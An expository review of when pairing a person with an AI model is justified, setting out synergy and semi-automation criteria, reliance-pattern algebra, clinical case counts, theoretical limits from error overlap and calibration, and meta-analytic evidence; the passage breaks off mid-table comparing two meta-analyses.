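# Synergy and Semi-Automation: When Combining a Person and an AI Model Is Justified

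## The three options and the two criteria

Many tasks that once needed a trained person can now be done by the person without help (the *human alone*), by an AI model without help (the *model alone*), or by a *team* of the two. Hospitals that read mammograms, platforms that check whether posts are true, and firms that answer questions about financial reports all face this choice. A team is any fixed arrangement in which both the person and the model contribute to the outcome, whether they both look at every case or divide the cases between them.

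Two things can justify a team. The first is synergy, the term researchers use when the team does the task better than either member would alone. The second can be called *semi-automation*. Here the team does the task better than the model alone, with much less human work than the person alone would need, so it can be worth having even if its results are somewhat worse than the person's. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, where they urge designers to ask whether a job that people already do needs AI at all, and whether the gain would be in "efficiency or efficacy, or both".

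Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, trace the hope of synergy to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote before any machine could deliver it. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, predicted that people and computers in close partnership would do intellectual work "much more effectively than man alone". He compared the partnership only with a person working alone, since computers of the time could rival people in just a few narrow areas. He also wanted to save labour: he had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on finding information, plotting graphs and other preparation, much of which a machine could do better. He thought less of "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to be fully automatic and which left people with whatever had proved infeasible to automate. Human-factors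 engineers, who study how people work with machines, later built scales running from manual work to full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten levels; on the middle ones the machine suggests, recommends or decides, and the person decides, approves or vetoes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked how far to automate each of four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These scales describe how work is divided but don't measure whether that division works better than the alternatives.

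### Why a team needs a justification

A team takes the time and money that both members require, plus more to make them work together. Someone has to build the screen that shows the model's advice or the rule that routes the cases, train the person to use it, and decide what happens when the person and model disagree. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* that sustained back-and-forth with a model can add steps to a task.

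Breast screening gives some idea of how much work combining a person and an AI model can add. In programmes where two people read each mammogram, AI can replace the second reader, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares the two practices at two centres. With AI, human readings fell by half, but the number of cases that went to arbitration rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The estimated saving in reading time was therefore 40%, which is still large but smaller than the drop in readings.

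The natural default is therefore to use whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI model. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) observe that most people who discuss the potential of human–AI systems assume the combination outperforms both, because "otherwise, they would just use the best of the two".

The best of the two may be expensive, though, which is when the labour-saving reason applies. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses between no automation, partial automation and full automation to minimise its costs. Each further gain in a model's accuracy costs more than the last, and the near-perfect accuracy often required to replace the person can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. The firm stops where the next gain would cost more than the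 labour it saves, and keeps people for the rest of the work. If the fixed cost of development alone exceeds any possible saving, the firm automates nothing.

Li and colleagues fitted this model to computer-vision tasks in the US economy. They found that a single firm could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The figure depends heavily on who pays for development. When many firms share one AI service, they split the fixed cost, and the cheapest arrangement moves towards more automation with only a small human share.

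### Augmentation, synergy and semi-automation

As an initial performance measure for comparing a person, a model and a team, we can count the errors each makes on the same set of cases. The human alone makes $E_H$ errors, the model alone makes $E_M$, and the team makes $E_T$. The human alone needs $W_H$ hours to do the work, and the team needs $W_T$ hours of human work.

- *Augmentation* means $E_T < E_H$: the team beats the human alone, whatever the model alone would achieve.
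- *Synergy* means $E_T < E_H$ and $E_T < E_M$: the team beats both.
- *Semi-automation* means $E_T < E_M$ and $W_T < W_H$, with any excess of $E_T$ over $E_H$ small enough for the saved hours to be worth it.

Augmentation is the easiest of these to show, but it doesn't mean that the team does better than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The people alone were right 55% of the time, people with a model's predictions 69%, and the model alone 73%. Anyone free to use the model alone would have had better results and paid no wages. The same experimenters also asked people to classify photographs of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate model. This time the team achieved synergy, with 90% accuracy compared with 81% for the people alone and 73% for the model alone.

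The bird task also shows that augmentation and synergy coincide when the person is stronger than the model, because a team that beats the person then also beats the model. When the model is stronger, a team can beat the person but still do worse than the model. Augmentation can still be the right target in that case if law, ethics or safety rules out using the model alone, because the person working alone is then the only alternative to the team. Otherwise the comparison should include the model alone, which experimenters often omit. *AutoAnalysis*, an automated review of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found that the average team beats the human alone but falls short of synergy. However, only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the model alone, so for the rest we can't tell whether adding the person improved on the model's performance.

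Papers use these terms differently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "complementarity" and "synergy" interchangeably and defines the result by the same two inequalities, but with the probability of a correct decision instead of a count of errors. Some authors also use "complementarity" for the differences in strengths that might produce such a result. "Augmentation" can also refer to a design. Irons and colleagues use it to mean that the AI system informs and the person decides, without implying that the decisions get better.

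The term "semi-automation" is even less settled. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies "semi-automated" to tasks that require human oversight and control for some portions. In medical evidence reviews, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, semi-automated screening means that software sorts or filters the citations and reviewers verify which ones to include. Li and colleagues use the term partial automation. All of these describe how people and machines divide the work. The semi-automation criterion is stricter because it also requires the combination to save enough human time and do better than the model alone.

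### Advice on every case, or a division of the cases

Teams come in two basic arrangements, which Campagner and colleagues call judgment integration and delegation. In judgment integration, the model gives advice on every case and the person decides. In delegation, some cases go to the model and the rest to the person, and whichever receives a case makes the final judgment alone. Research has concentrated on advice. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output.

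Advice can save only so much labour, because a person must still make every decision and the human hours grow with the number of cases. For this sort of reason, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, has the AI system make a large volume of decisions on its own.

The usual way to divide cases, which can be called *selective automation*, is for the model to decide those on which it is confident and the person to decide the others. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two cut-offs on the model's score. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Moving the cut-offs further apart sends more cases to review, but in simulations doing so eventually brought no further benefit.

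The same approach works for generated text. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for deciding which AI-written answers an organisation can release without human review. Experts first judge a sample of outputs, and their judgments set the score an answer must reach to be released. On a set of financial questions, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24% as experts judged more outputs, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. People still had to review about three quarters of the answers, so selective automation does not always remove most of the work.

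Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compared advice with division in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants classified statements as true or false, and GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. When that probability was close to 0 or 1, participants who saw it did worse than they would have done by following it, mainly because they put too much weight on their own information. The best policy therefore let the model decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the model's estimate. Advice helped when people had to make every decision, but once the model decided the confident cases, the benefit of showing people its estimate on the rest was too small to detect.

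The best option can change with the model. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best team would still send some statements to people, but it would barely beat the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar tipping point from theory. It assumes that people neglect the overlap between their own information and the model's, and so count shared evidence twice. Once the model is good enough, it then beats both the human alone and the advised human. This happens as soon as the model overtakes the person if the overlap is severe, but only once the model is clearly better if the overlap is modest, because its advice then still gives the person new information.

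Dividing cases between a person and a model can achieve synergy as well as semi-automation, so the two arrangements, advice and division, don't match the two criteria one to one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) gives a medical example in which doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on 4%, while the best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the cases and had an error rate far above its average on a small group, which could go to the doctors. This division meets both criteria because the team makes fewer errors than either member alone and the doctors are spared much of the work.

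### An invented case

This example uses fictitious numbers to illustrate the criteria. Suppose an organisation must classify 10,000 cases a year as positive or negative, and 1,000 of them are actually positive. A positive case might be a scan that shows a tumour or a fraudulent payment. The organisation can choose from four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Errors a year | Human hours a year |
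|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The person, on all 10,000 cases | 500 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | The model, on all 10,000 cases | 1,000 | 0 |
| Team A | The person, on all 10,000 cases, with the model's advice | 450 | 1,100 |
| Team B | The model on 7,000 confident cases, the person on 3,000 | 570 | 300 |

The human alone spends six minutes on a case and gets 5% of them wrong. The model gets 10% wrong. (So would a rubber stamp that marked every case negative, which is a warning about how little a bare count of errors reveals when positives are rare.)

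Team A meets the synergy criterion, since 450 errors are fewer than both 500 and 1,000. It fails the semi-automation criterion because it takes more human time than the person working alone. The extra 100 hours come to 36 seconds a case, about what it might take to read the advice and think about it. An organisation short of staff could reasonably decline Team A despite its synergy.

Team B makes 70 more errors than the human alone, so it achieves neither synergy nor augmentation. But it makes 430 fewer errors than the model alone and frees 700 of the person's 1,000 hours. Assuming for now that those hours are worth more to the organisation than avoiding the 70 extra errors, Team B meets the semi-automation criterion. Testing only for augmentation would have ruled it out.

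We can see where Team B's 570 errors come from by separating the 7,000 cases on which the model is confident from the 3,000 on which it is not.

| | 7,000 easy cases | 3,000 hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 140 errors (2%) | 360 errors (12%) | 500 |
| Model alone | 210 errors (3%) | 790 errors (26%) | 1,000 |
| Team B | 210 errors, by the model | 360 errors, by the person | 570 |

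The person's row rests on the assumption that someone who sees only hard cases handles them as well and as quickly as when they are mixed with easy ones. In practice, hard cases probably take longer than six minutes each, so 300 hours may be too low.

Given that, Team B beats the model only because the person takes the hard cases and makes 360 errors on them, where the model would have made 790. It does worse than the person alone because the model makes 210 errors on the easy cases, compared with the 140 the person would have made. The model is good on the easy cases but not quite as good as the person. As long as that holds, giving it those cases can save time but cannot produce synergy.

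## The synergy criterion: what must happen for a team to beat both members

Team A in the invented case makes 450 errors a year, compared with 500 for the person alone and 1,000 for the model alone. If the person always kept her own answer, or always adopted the model's, the team could only equal that member. To beat both, she has to choose well when the two disagree. Campagner and colleagues give exact conditions for this. They assume nothing about how the person thinks or how the model works, and need to know only whether the person's first judgment, the model's output and the final decision were each right in each case.

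### The eight reliance patterns

Suppose the task has two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". We can describe each case with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order person, model, final decision. This gives eight possible *reliance patterns*.

| Pattern | Person's first judgment | Model's output | Final decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | The shared error stands |
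| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | The person abandons a shared error |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | The person rejects right advice (a wrong override) |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The person adopts right advice |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | The person adopts wrong advice |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The person rejects wrong advice (a right override) |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | The person abandons a shared right answer |
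| 111 | right | right | right | The shared right answer stands |

Let $p_{101}$ be the share of cases that follow pattern 101, and so on. The team is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the model is right in the four with 1 in the middle. So the team beats the model when

$$p_{001}+p_{011}+p_{101}+p_{111} > p_{010}+p_{011}+p_{110}+p_{111}.$$

Two terms appear on both sides and cancel. The same steps work for the comparison with the person, who is right in the four patterns that begin with 1. Synergy therefore amounts to two inequalities:

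$$p_{101}-p_{010} > p_{110}-p_{001} \quad \text{(the team beats the model)}$$

$$p_{011}-p_{100} > p_{110}-p_{001} \quad \text{(the team beats the person)}$$

This is Theorem 4 of Campagner and colleagues. It holds for any team on a task of this kind, because it only rearranges the definition of synergy. The left-hand sides measure how well the person settles disagreements. The right-hand side is a penalty for abandoning answers on which both members were right, minus any credit for abandoning shared errors.

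Usually a person whose first judgment matches the model's has little reason to change it. Campagner and colleagues call this condition *Agreement*: if the two members give the same answer, the final decision keeps it. Then $p_{001}$ and $p_{110}$ are both zero, and the two inequalities become simpler:

- *Human Correction*, $p_{101} > p_{010}$: when the person overrides the model, the person is right more often than not.
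- *Algorithmic Correction*, $p_{011} > p_{100}$: when the person gives way to the model, the model is right more often than not.

Under Agreement, a team achieves synergy if and only if it meets both conditions (Theorem 1). This is because a team can outperform the model only on cases where their decisions differ, and under Agreement those are exactly the overrides. Adopting good advice helps the team beat the person but not the model. If one member is more accurate, a single condition is enough. For example, if the model is more accurate, Human Correction guarantees that the team beats the model and therefore the person.

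Suppose that in Team A the person and the model are both wrong on 300 of the 10,000 cases. Then the person is right on the other 700 of the model's 1,000 errors, and the model is right on the other 200 of the person's 500. Suppose also that the person keeps her right answer on 650 of those 700 cases and gives way on 50. On the 200 cases where the model is right and she is wrong, she adopts its advice on 100 and rejects it on 100. The team's errors are then 300 + 50 + 100 = 450. Right overrides outnumber wrong ones by 650 to 100, and right adoptions outnumber wrong ones by 100 to 50, so Team A meets both conditions.

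### Two clinical cases from the counts

Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians made a diagnosis without help, saw an AI system's output, and then made a final decision. Without a record of the first diagnosis, researchers could not tell an override from an adoption.

In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI system. Over 1,548 decisions, their first judgments were right 1,181 times, the AI system was right 1,242 times and the final decisions were right 1,196 times. The radiologists adopted right advice 46 times and wrong advice 21 times, so they met Algorithmic Correction. But they overrode the AI system correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times, so they failed Human Correction. They also abandoned a right answer they shared with the AI system 11 times and a shared wrong answer once.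 The team achieved augmentation without synergy, since it made 15 more right decisions than the radiologists alone but 46 fewer than the AI system alone.

The result was different when 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with a real AI tool. The team was right on 8,490 of 10,580 decisions, 359 more than the endoscopists' first judgments (8,131) and 775 more than the tool alone (7,715). When the endoscopists disagreed with the tool, they overrode it rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and adopted its answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. When they agreed with it, they abandoned a wrong answer 245 times and a right one 173 times.

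### All seven cases and the "dominance trap"

The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Task | Human alone | Model alone | Team | Right / wrong overrides | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 / 238 | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 / 102 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 / 649 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 / 350 | No |
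| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 / 345 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 / 9 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 / 251 | Yes |

The team beat the human alone in all seven studies but achieved synergy in only three. The X-ray study achieved it even though its clinicians broke the Agreement condition by abandoning more shared right answers (16) than shared errors (10). Their margins of correction, 36 on overrides and 33 on adopted advice, far exceeded the penalty of 6. Participants in the ulcerative colitis study rejected right advice 345 times and adopted it only 174 times, but their 494 right overrides were enough for synergy.

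In all four failures the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues infer a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation very well. When clinicians in the failures were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer about 85–91% of the time, compared with 64–90% in the successes. The problem was that when they were wrong and the model was right, they took its advice only 16–41% of the time.

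Some of the pattern is arithmetic, since a stronger model leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. In the bleeding study, the clinician alone was right on 485 decisions and the model alone on 1,025. The clinicians kept their right answer on 85% of the 485. To meet Human Correction, they would have had to reject the model's right advice on less than 40% of the 1,025, but they rejected it on 63%.

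The counts show where each team lost its chance of synergy. In these four failures, people rejected correct advice. But seven cases like these can't settle whether a strong model causes people to intervene badly. No one varied the model's strength while keeping the task and the clinicians the same. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI system, and three drew on the same pool of 274 participants. The cases also don't test the theorems, which are algebra and would hold in any data.

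### Why no simple rule can guarantee synergy

All of these counts require knowing the correct answers. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, we can establish complementarity only after the fact. When making a decision, the person knows that she disagrees with the model but not which of them is right. An obvious substitute is to use confidence, either by averaging the two members' probabilities or by following whichever member is surer.

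Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither method is safe in general. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The task has two possible answers, and the measure is the share of right answers.
- Each member gives a *calibrated* probability that the answer is positive. Of all the cases to which a member gives 70%, for example, 70% really are positive.
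- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer, with no randomness and no other information about the case.
- The two members' predictions can be related in any way.

The theorem shows that if such a rule never does worse than the less accurate member, whatever the mix of cases, it must always follow the same member, except where the other is completely certain. (Ties at exactly 50% are a minor exception.) Any rule that does more to combine the two will be less accurate than both for some mixes of cases.

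A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how this can happen. Take these 12 cases:

| Number of cases | True answer | Person's probability of positive | Model's probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | negative | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | positive | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | positive | 100% | 70% |

Both members are calibrated. The person gives 40% to five cases, of which two are positive, and the model gives 70% to ten cases, of which seven are positive. Adding 12 more cases, in which the person's and the model's probabilities are swapped, brings the total to 24. If each member answers "positive" whenever its probability is above 50%, each gets 19 of the 24 cases right.

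Averaging the two probabilities gets only 18 cases right. On the three negative cases in the table, the average is 55%, so the rule gives the wrong answer, "positive". It is also wrong on the three mirrored cases. Following the more confident member also gets 18 right, because 70% is further from 50% than 40% is. The person's 40% is accurate across all the cases where she gives it, but none of those cases is positive when the model gives 70%.

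Someone with a record of both members' past probabilities and the true answers would notice this, and could get all 24 cases right by answering "negative" whenever one member gave 40% and the other 70%. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this problem, which are data on how the members' predictions together relate to the outcomes, or independence between the members. The exception for certainty offers a third, since a calibrated member who is completely certain is always right. They compare this exception to tennis and soccer, where referees leave some line and offside calls to a machine. The performance measure also matters, because a simple average never does worse than the worse member if we score probabilities by their squared error instead of counting right answers.

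The theorem means that good calibration alone cannot guarantee that a team will be worth having. Synergy is still possible, and the theorem doesn't imply that it is rare. A radiologist, for example, can look at the scan again, and so has more to go on than two probabilities.

### How far the two members' errors may overlap

Even someone who settled every disagreement correctly could not fix the cases on which both members are wrong, if all she can do is choose between their answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use this fact to put a ceiling on the possible gain. Let $\Omega$ be the share of cases on which only the person is right and $R$ the share on which only the model is right. A perfect chooser is right whenever at least one member is, so she beats the model by $\Omega$ and the person by $R$. Her gain over the better member is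 therefore

$$G = \min(\Omega, R).$$

We can also write this limit in terms of how much the errors overlap. Let $e_H$ and $e_M$ be the two error rates, and let $C$ be the share of cases on which both are wrong minus the share we would expect if their errors were independent, $e_H e_M$. Then

$$\Omega = (1-e_H)\,e_M - C, \qquad R = (1-e_M)\,e_H - C.$$

At fixed error rates, each extra case of shared error takes one case away from both $\Omega$ and $R$.

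In the invented case, the person and the model share 300 errors, only the person is right on 700 cases, and only the model is right on 200. A perfect chooser would make 300 errors, 200 fewer than the person. Team A achieves 50 of that possible reduction of 200. If the errors were independent, the two members would share only 50, and a perfect chooser would make only those 50 errors. If the model were also wrong on all 500 cases the person got wrong, choosing between their answers could not improve on the person's results.

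That last situation corresponds to an error correlation of only 0.69, because two members with different error rates can never make exactly the same errors. The correlation at which synergy becomes impossible therefore depends on the two error rates.

This bound holds however confidence and errors are distributed, but it assumes that the team always picks one of the two answers. A team can in principle exceed the bound when the person abandons an error that both made, as the endoscopists did 245 times.

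Shi and colleagues measured this ceiling on 3,957 questions related to the oversight of AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The errors of people and models had a correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a second model was less useful as a partner than the people were. But across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best automatic way of choosing between the answers did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better member.

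*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a much stricter limit. It claims that no rule that relies on the members' answers and confidence can achieve synergy if their error correlation is above a certain threshold. For two equally accurate members, the paper puts the threshold at roughly their accuracy, so two members who are each right 80% of the time would need an error correlation below about 0.8.

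This threshold is not a sound basis for decisions because the approximation applies only to members who do barely better than chance. At 80% accuracy, the formula behind it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The impossibility claim also fails in the paper's own model. There, each member receives a signal that is higher on average for positive cases but blurred by normally distributed noise, and its confidence reveals the signal. Suppose the average signals for positive and negative cases lie $d$ standard deviations apart for both members, and their noise has correlation $r$. Adding the two signals doubles the distance between the averages, but multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by only $\sqrt{2+2r}$. The combined signal therefore separates the cases by

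$$\frac{2d}{\sqrt{2+2r}} = d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}},$$

which is greater than $d$ whenever $r$ is below 1. If positives and negatives are equally common, two members who are each right 80% of the time would together be right about 88% of the time with independent noise, 83% with a correlation of 0.5 and 81% with a correlation of 0.9. The benefit shrinks steadily but doesn't vanish at a threshold. Guo and colleagues' data on image classification are consistent with this. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, and pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3%.

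The calculation supposes that someone knows how good each member is and how their errors are related. With a new model, or a new task, people often don't. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how accurate she is and can compare her forecasts with the model's, but doesn't know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. They ask when she can be sure of gaining from the model, measured by squared error. In their basic model, with normally distributed errors, the condition is

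$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the noise in her signal}}{\text{total variance of her signal}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest between her errors and the model's. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, $\gamma$ is at most zero, and she only needs to know that the model's forecasts have some minimum covariance with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the model has to be better, or her own forecasts noisier, for the condition to hold. The condition compares the team with the forecaster alone, so it guarantees augmentation, but it guarantees synergy only if she is the stronger member.

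Byun and Wilder compared the errors in human forecasts with those in forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. Their cautious method of combining the human and model forecasts gave no measurable improvement for future events and a very small one for the experiments.

Overlap also matters when people use advice imperfectly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the model does better alone once its ability passes the tipping point. When overlap is moderate, there is also a lower limit on ability, below which the model's advice does more harm through double counting than good through new information. Synergy is then possible only between these two limits, and this range narrows and eventually disappears as overlap grows.

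### Where useful differences come from

Synergy depends on members who err on different cases. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main sources of this difference: the members may have different information or different abilities. The paper also distinguishes a team's potential synergy from the amount it actually realises. Team A, for example, could have gained 200 cases but gained only 50.

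*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of team members with different information. A medical AI system may draw on millions of publications and health records, while a doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things about that patient that those sources don't contain. Different abilities can matter even when both members see the same material. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a study of how AI explanations affect teams, describes a system for quiz players in which the AI memorised and quickly retrieved relevant documents, while people combined the evidence and reasoned about it.

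The two sources need different designs. Differences in ability often show up in past results, so an organisation can learn, for instance, that a model does badly on blurred scans and send those scans to a person. Differences in information are harder for an automatic router to use. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router must identify quite precisely where each member is better, and that this is unattainable when the person relies on information the system can't observe. For example, if a patient mentioned something last year and nobody wrote it down, a router can't use it to send the case to the doctor.

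An organisation could let the doctor decide when to step in, but she would then have to guess where the model is weak. It could also record what she knows and give that information to the model, which might well make the model more accurate and leave the doctor less to add. In that case, results would improve while the potential for synergy fell, so synergy is not worth preserving for its own sake.

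### Why the most accurate model may not be the best partner

Suppose the organisation in the invented case could replace its model with one that makes 1,500 errors instead of 1,000, but only 100 of them are on cases the person also gets wrong, down from 300. The new model is worse alone, but it is right on 400 of the person's 500 errors, compared with 200 for the old model. A perfect chooser would therefore make 100 errors instead of 300.

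Switching to the less accurate model would raise the highest accuracy the team could reach, but it might not help in practice, because the person would have more chances to take bad advice. She would have to settle 1,800 disagreements a year instead of 900, and her first answer would already be right on 1,400 of them. If she deferred to the new model on even a third of those 1,400, she would make more than 460 new errors, which would erase any possible gain.

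Byun and Wilder found a real, if small, example. They prompted the model to argue against the obvious view when it predicted the results of social science experiments. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation between its errors and people's changed from 0.22 to −0.34. The error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the best forecast from the human predictions alone. Prompting was not a reliable way to get this effect, since only this one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they tried turned a positive correlation negative.

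A model can also be a better partner because its confidence is more useful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case herself. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $\beta$ points, and solving the case costs her $\lambda$ points of effort. If she is right with probability $a$ when she works on a case, she should accept the model's answer whenever its confidence is at least

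$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who is always right, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cut-off is 75%. Below it, she ignores the model's answer, so whether that answer is right makes no difference to the team. Training can therefore sacrifice accuracy on those cases if this makes the model right and confident on more of the others.

Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to maximize the team's score instead of its own accuracy, using an artificial dataset designed to show the effect. The model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the team's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. This score counts saved effort as well as right answers, so it mixes synergy with the labour-saving reason for using a team.

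The approach did not work well on the four real datasets tested, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's expected score, calculated from the model's own confidence, usually rose, but its actual score fell on all four. The users were simulated and followed the cut-off perfectly. The study proves that the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but it doesn't provide a dependable way to train a better one.

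Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, reach a similar conclusion for cases that a person hands over entirely. In their example, people never let an AI agent that books flights handle business trips, because the right choice depends on company rules and schedules that it can't see. Its performance on those trips is therefore irrelevant, and the designer should train it for the personal trips that people do hand over, even if it then gets worse at business travel. Greenwood and colleagues prove that a person teamed with the best delegate can outperform the same person teamed with the most accurate stand-alone agent by an arbitrarily large margin.

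Finding that delegate is difficult because people change what they hand over as the agent changes. The designer has to choose which groups of cases the agent should be good at, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Greenwood and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. A designer can instead retrain the agent repeatedly on whatever people currently hand over. In Greenwood and colleagues' simulations, this often produced a good delegate, but it could also settle on a design that no small change would improve, even though a quite different one would have served the team better.

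## How often teams achieve synergy

Team A is an invented example. To find out how often real teams achieve synergy, researchers need many experiments that each measure the person, the model and the team on the same task. They can then combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, which averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The most recent large meta-analysis is *AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026.

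### How AutoAnalysis works

AI agents do almost all the work of *AutoAnalysis*. They started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the results change as new papers appear.

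Papers qualified if they were in English, had passed peer review, and reported an experiment comparing people using generative AI with people working alone. They did not have to test the model alone. An agent extracted one *effect size* from each paper for every combination of experiment, treatment and outcome, 1,955 in all. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from a different company repeat samples of the work. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals for abstracts and 83% for full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the effect sizes it checked. These audits were small, and the two models could have made the same mistakes.

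The effect sizes are in *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and a team scores 5 points higher on average, *g* is about 0.5. Using standard deviations makes it possible to average results from experiments that used different scales, but the same 5-point difference gives a larger *g* in an experiment where people's scores varied less.

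Teams outperformed the human alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. However, teams did worse than the better of their two members alone (*g* = −0.35), so the average team achieved augmentation but not synergy.

The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The 171 effect sizes with a test of the model alone come from only 54 experiments, and researchers who include that test may study different tasks than researchers who don't. Eight of the 54 experiments had unusual results, and without them the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. When the person and the model are about equally good, chance determines which scores higher in the experiment, and the team has to beat the luckier one.

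The results also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. An organisation therefore can't assume that its own team would fall short by the average 0.35, or at all. The average also doesn't show how often teams achieve synergy, because a few very bad teams could make it negative even if many others achieved synergy.

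The average also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. A team that finishes sooner but makes no fewer mistakes counts as an improvement on the human alone, as does a team that takes just as long but makes fewer mistakes. Some of the 0.53 may therefore be saved labour, which belongs under semi-automation. An organisation choosing between the two reasons for a team can't separate them using this average.

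### The same pattern in older systems

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues did a conventional meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images or predict outcomes. The meta-analysis included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, so its synergy result had a broader base of evidence than the one in *AutoAnalysis*.

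| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Mostly non-generative AI | Generative AI |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
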